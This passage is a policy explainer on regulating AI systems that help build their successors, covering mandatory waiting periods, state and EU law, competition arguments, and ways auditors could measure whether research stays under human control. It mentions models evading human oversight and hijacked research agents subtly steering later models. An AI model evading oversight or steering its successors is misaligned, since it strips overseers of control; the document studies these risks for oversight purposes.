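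A wait like this slows a company most when progress is fastest. Research continues with the old model during the wait, so the company loses little time if the new model is only slightly more useful. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the company does in 14 days what it could have done in about 11.7, a loss of just over two days. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the company loses 12.6 days.

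The waiting period also limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. If each generation were 10% more capable than the last, 26 generations would multiply capability by about 12, and four would multiply it by about 1.5. But the rule doesn't limit the gain per generation. It also applies only to new models, so a company could keep improving the scaffold around an old one, the kind of change that improved the Darwin Gödel Machine.

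A required wait gives people time to examine the new model, but nobody has to approve anything when it ends. The process is human-gated only if somebody can extend the wait when the examination goes badly.

### What the law requires inside a company

Rules about releasing products do not apply to a model that only its developer uses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover this internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state regular, nonpublic summaries of their assessments of these risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents.

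Neither law requires a person to approve a model's improvements or limits how fast they happen. Developers also write their own frameworks, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore make stricter promises in its voluntary policy than in the document the state can enforce.

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models mostly when a company puts them on the market. One of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the legal articles) excludes a model used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A company might claim this exclusion for a model it uses only for research. A regulator could reply that the model is essential to a product if it writes most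 of the code for a successor the company will sell.

Amodei wants a US federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Under his proposal, companies that complied with the law could still be sued for harm they cause through carelessness.

### Objections to slowing down

Competition gives every company a reason to remove slow human steps, and a company that keeps them when others don't may fall behind. Anthropic gave this reason for weakening its own policy in February. Amodei's answer is partly what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy good practices to attract employees and customers. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made on the same day as Anthropic's, supports him. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, so the promise is weak evidence that competitors would copy a more demanding restriction. A law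 that applied to all of them would deal with the problem more directly.

Amodei also worries that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is one reason he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Slowing careful developers would then leave the technology to less careful ones. But he argues that the American lead is large enough to allow some delay for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. Because the lead is limited, this argument supports a delay of months better than an indefinite pause.

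AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules and seeking an international agreement later. The US would then not have to wait for China, and a working domestic system could show other countries how to verify compliance. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated how hard it would be to control self-improving AI.

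In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the present race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when led by the company that is winning. Amodei has since agreed that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and his legislation would give the government the final decision on unsafe models. Karpf's objection still applies to the details of the rules, because a company that helps write them can choose limits it already meets. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want the government to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

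Internal rules are also hard to verify. Anthropic says it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) questions whether outsiders can verify this, since they did not see the original date and will not see the training begin. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Better methods for supervising agents, for example, can make a model both safer and more useful for research. An evaluator inside the company could check such cases, but only with access to records of what the new model did during the wait.

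### What an outsider would have to measure

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) classify how AI contributes to its own improvement and propose policies meant to work whether progress is fast or slow. They found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. They also found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. The last figure would be especially useful for judging whether people still choose the direction of research.

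Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a security problem. An agent that works on training code has access to some of a company's most sensitive systems, so an attacker who took control of it could subtly influence later models. A reviewer who checked only whether each new model scored better could miss this.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes more detailed proposals. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The important measure is the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can narrow this gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more work than they can follow. Knowing how much research AI does is therefore not enough to tell whether people are losing control.

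Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record which actions their AI systems may take without permission, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Companies should also check whether reviewers caught past mistakes, though this takes more work. Governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry-wide totals. Staff surveys are easier to run but need care. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's survey, METR asked for more detailed answer options.

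The same metrics could show whether safety research is keeping up. Business Today reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative and wants other companies to publish similar ones. Tracking the figures over time would make them more useful, since a drop in safety's share during an acceleration would be an early warning.

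To find out whether a process is human-gated, an auditor could pick accepted changes at random and look for a person's approval dated before each one took effect. If all of 300 changes had such an approval, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes had gone through without one, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A more direct test would be to have the reviewers stop approving changes for a day. Any change that still took effect did not need their approval.

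Both tests show only that approval is necessary, and reviewers may still approve almost everything. The auditor would need to know how many planted harmful changes the reviewers reject, how long they spend on each decision, and whether they can explain a change they approved the week before. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it could help competitors go faster. Companies have a much weaker reason to keep counts of approvals and rejections secret, because these reveal almost nothing about how to train a better model.
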